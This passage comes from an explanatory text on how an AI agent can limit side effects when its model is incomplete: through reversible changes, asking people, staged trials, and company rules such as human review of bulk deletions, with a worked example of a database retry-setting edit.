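| Reversible acts | How to restore the earlier state, and who acts on the change meanwhile | Giving up useful irreversible acts | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Asking | When to ask, and whom | People's time, and delay | Whatever the other person also misses |
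| Small stages | What to measure, and under what conditions | Time and extra equipment | Effects that are rare, late or outside the trial |

An agent calculates a horizon value or a side-effect penalty within its own model, so a missing variable usually makes the result unreliable. Reversibility classes are slightly better because someone else can write them, but they also depend on a correct list of effects. Asking someone or acting in stages can bring in facts the model lacks. The agent should try these first when it has good reason to think its model is incomplete, provided its first trial can't do serious damage.

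The rules work better together than alone. For the retry edit, the agent could compare retrying at one layer with retrying at three, save the old setting, ask the database's owner whether other services retry, and simulate a database failure before applying the change. This might take an hour of people's time. At $100 an hour, it is worth doing if it lowers the chance of a million-dollar outage by more than 0.01 percentage points.

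The agent still has to realise that this edit is worth the hour of checking. If it doesn't suspect the database, it has no reason to simulate a failure or find the database's owner. The company can address this by requiring the checks whenever an easily recognised condition is met, such as a change to a default that several services share, whether or not the agent foresees a problem. That rule would not have covered Grigorev's clean-up, which needed a separate rule, such as requiring a person to review the full list before any command that deletes more than one resource.
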